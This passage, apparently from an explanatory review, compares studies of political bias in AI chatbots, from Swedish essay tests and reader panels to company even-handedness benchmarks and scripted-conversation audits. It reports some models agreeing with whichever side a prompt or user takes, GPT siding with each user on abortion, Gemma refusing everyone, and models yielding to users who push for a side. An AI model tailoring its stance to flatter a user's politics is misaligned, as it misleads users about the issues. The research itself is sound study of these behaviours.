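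| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +0.79 | +1.92 |

These proposals point in opposite political directions, but the other models wrote in favour of both. Their essays seem to show agreement bias. The prompts may have encouraged it, since one of the paper's examples of neutral wording asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that argues for proposals from both sides will score near the centre even though it isn't moderate on any of them.

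Grok took the conservative side both times. It was also more supportive than the other models of banning burqas in public and of imprisoning children. Its consistency across proposals worded in opposite ways is better evidence of a lean than its distance from any party. The size of these scores is less certain because they depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, which the researchers had not finished checking against human judgement.

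A Danish team instead asked models to choose positions, using statements from candidate tests of 2022 and 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). The models came from families including GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. The team concluded that chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice. Denmark and Sweden have similar party systems, so the different conclusions may be due more to the task than to the country.

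### What readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's 2025 study asked readers to judge political lean, whereas the tests so far rely on a scoring rule or a model. In the study, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of responses from 24 models on 30 political topics, giving 180,126 judgements. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model seemed to them to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

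When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, the responses became more ambivalent and readers saw less slant. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Language models were poor at predicting whether a person would find another model's response biased. This calls for caution about every study here that uses a model as the judge, although newer judges may do better.

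Readers can see slant in an accurate statement, so perceived slant is not necessarily a fault. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their result, because most of their topics are questions of values and people from both parties noticed the slant. Still, a response can seem left-leaning because of its tone, choice of examples or conclusion. The ratings don't separate these causes or measure how closely the content matches what Democrats believe.

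### Press and company tests

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 and sorted the arguments in their answers into left-leaning and right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya, marketed as conservative | 50% |
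| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, and if so, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a LessWrong post, objects that the Post limited answers to 30 words of ninth-grade English, and finds that ChatGPT usually gave both sides under more realistic conditions. Such a tight limit could well make a model drop the second side, but it doesn't force a one-sided answer, since Gemini fitted both sides into the same space. The Post's test is reasonable evidence of how these models differ when they must be brief, but it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's users see only one side.

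Anthropic's test, which uses pairs of opposing requests, produced a different order. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A high score means the model helps both sides equally well, but it doesn't show which side the model favours when a request takes neither.

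OpenAI instead varies the slant of the question across five levels and grades the answers for bias. Each company judged its own products by a definition of bias it had chosen.

Vetto, a vendor that publishes AI benchmarks, tested whether models stay neutral while simulated users push them to take a side. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test but came last in Vetto's, while Grok, Claude Opus and GPT ranked in the same order in both. The two results for Gemini are compatible because giving both sides in a single short answer is a different skill from resisting someone who keeps arguing.

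Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, shows how an average can hide what particular users experience. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT took each user's side and Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without simply agreeing with them, and answered almost nobody else. All six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the restraint on abortion comes from how developers built the systems, not from an inability to take sides.

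### Why the results disagree

Results for OpenAI's models show how much depends on the test:

| What the test measures | Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated choice | Swiss referenda | GPT-5.4 | Voted with the majority in 47 of 48 |
| Content of very short answers | Washington Post | GPT-5.5 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% |
| Content of longer texts | Swedish election study | GPT Chat Latest, May 2026 | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 issues |
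| Content of replies to natural prompts | Chalkidis | GPT 5.4 mini | 0.07 from the midpoint with neutral users |
| Balance between opposing requests | Anthropic | GPT-5 | 89% even-handed |

Someone could cite the second row as evidence that ChatGPT is heavily biased, or the third as evidence that it is neutral. The two tests used different models, but the Post and the Swedish team ran them within two months of each other, so the models' age is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The Post asked about American controversies and limited answers to 30 words, while the Swedish team asked for essays and posts about Swedish proposals and allowed about 1,000 tokens.

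A single model could produce all of these patterns without any of the results being wrong. Suppose it picks "oppose" on a survey item about the death penalty, but covers both sides when asked for an essay and writes equally good speeches for and against. A reader might still find the essay left-leaning because its most vivid example is a wrongful execution. The model would show a left lean on the survey, neutrality on a content test and balance on a paired test, while a panel of readers would report slant.

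Some political effects have no counterpart in a survey. In a user study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of a model for writing led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. A model could have no partisan lean and still make people's arguments less committed. Lerner and Yvon found another effect that a survey would miss: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models tend to produce worse translations for the parties whose texts they predict less well.

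Results also go out of date quickly. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, a change that he says a single bias score would miss. Even the figures from summer 2026 predate newer models from OpenAI and xAI. Convovo's October test covered a later generation and found lopsided voting advice from Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it measured the choices models stated when they were forbidden to hedge. It doesn't show whether those models' essays lean the same way.

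### What survey items still do best

Survey items are easy to repeat because each reply is one letter, which a simple program can read. A researcher can therefore test many items, paraphrases and askers. Bruinsma and colleagues needed 148,302 texts to test six models once per prompt, and then needed another model to judge every text. The judge may make errors, and it may have a political lean of its own.

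The content of a survey item also does not change, so this year's models and next year's all answer the same question about the border. Essays on border security can differ in which policy they discuss, how long they are and what they assume. When the essays' scores differ, it is harder to tell whether the models disagree or wrote about different things.

The main advantage of surveys is that real Democrats and Republicans have answered the same items. *IssueBench* could match only 20 of its 212 issues to voters' opinions, and those opinions came from volunteers on a website. Nobody has a representative sample of essays by Republicans to compare with a model's.

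These strengths make survey items a good starting point for testing whether a model's stated choices predict what it writes. Barmettler looked for a link across eight models, but a researcher could also look across issues within one model. They could ask the model 100 survey items directly, then have it write several texts on each issue from natural prompts. If the survey answers and texts were unrelated, their correlation would fall within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time, so the test could detect even a modest link. Röttger and colleagues found mismatches between older models' multiple-choice and written answers, which suggests that the link will be far from perfect. Knowing how strong it is for a particular model would help a researcher judge how much of the survey lean is likely to reach users.
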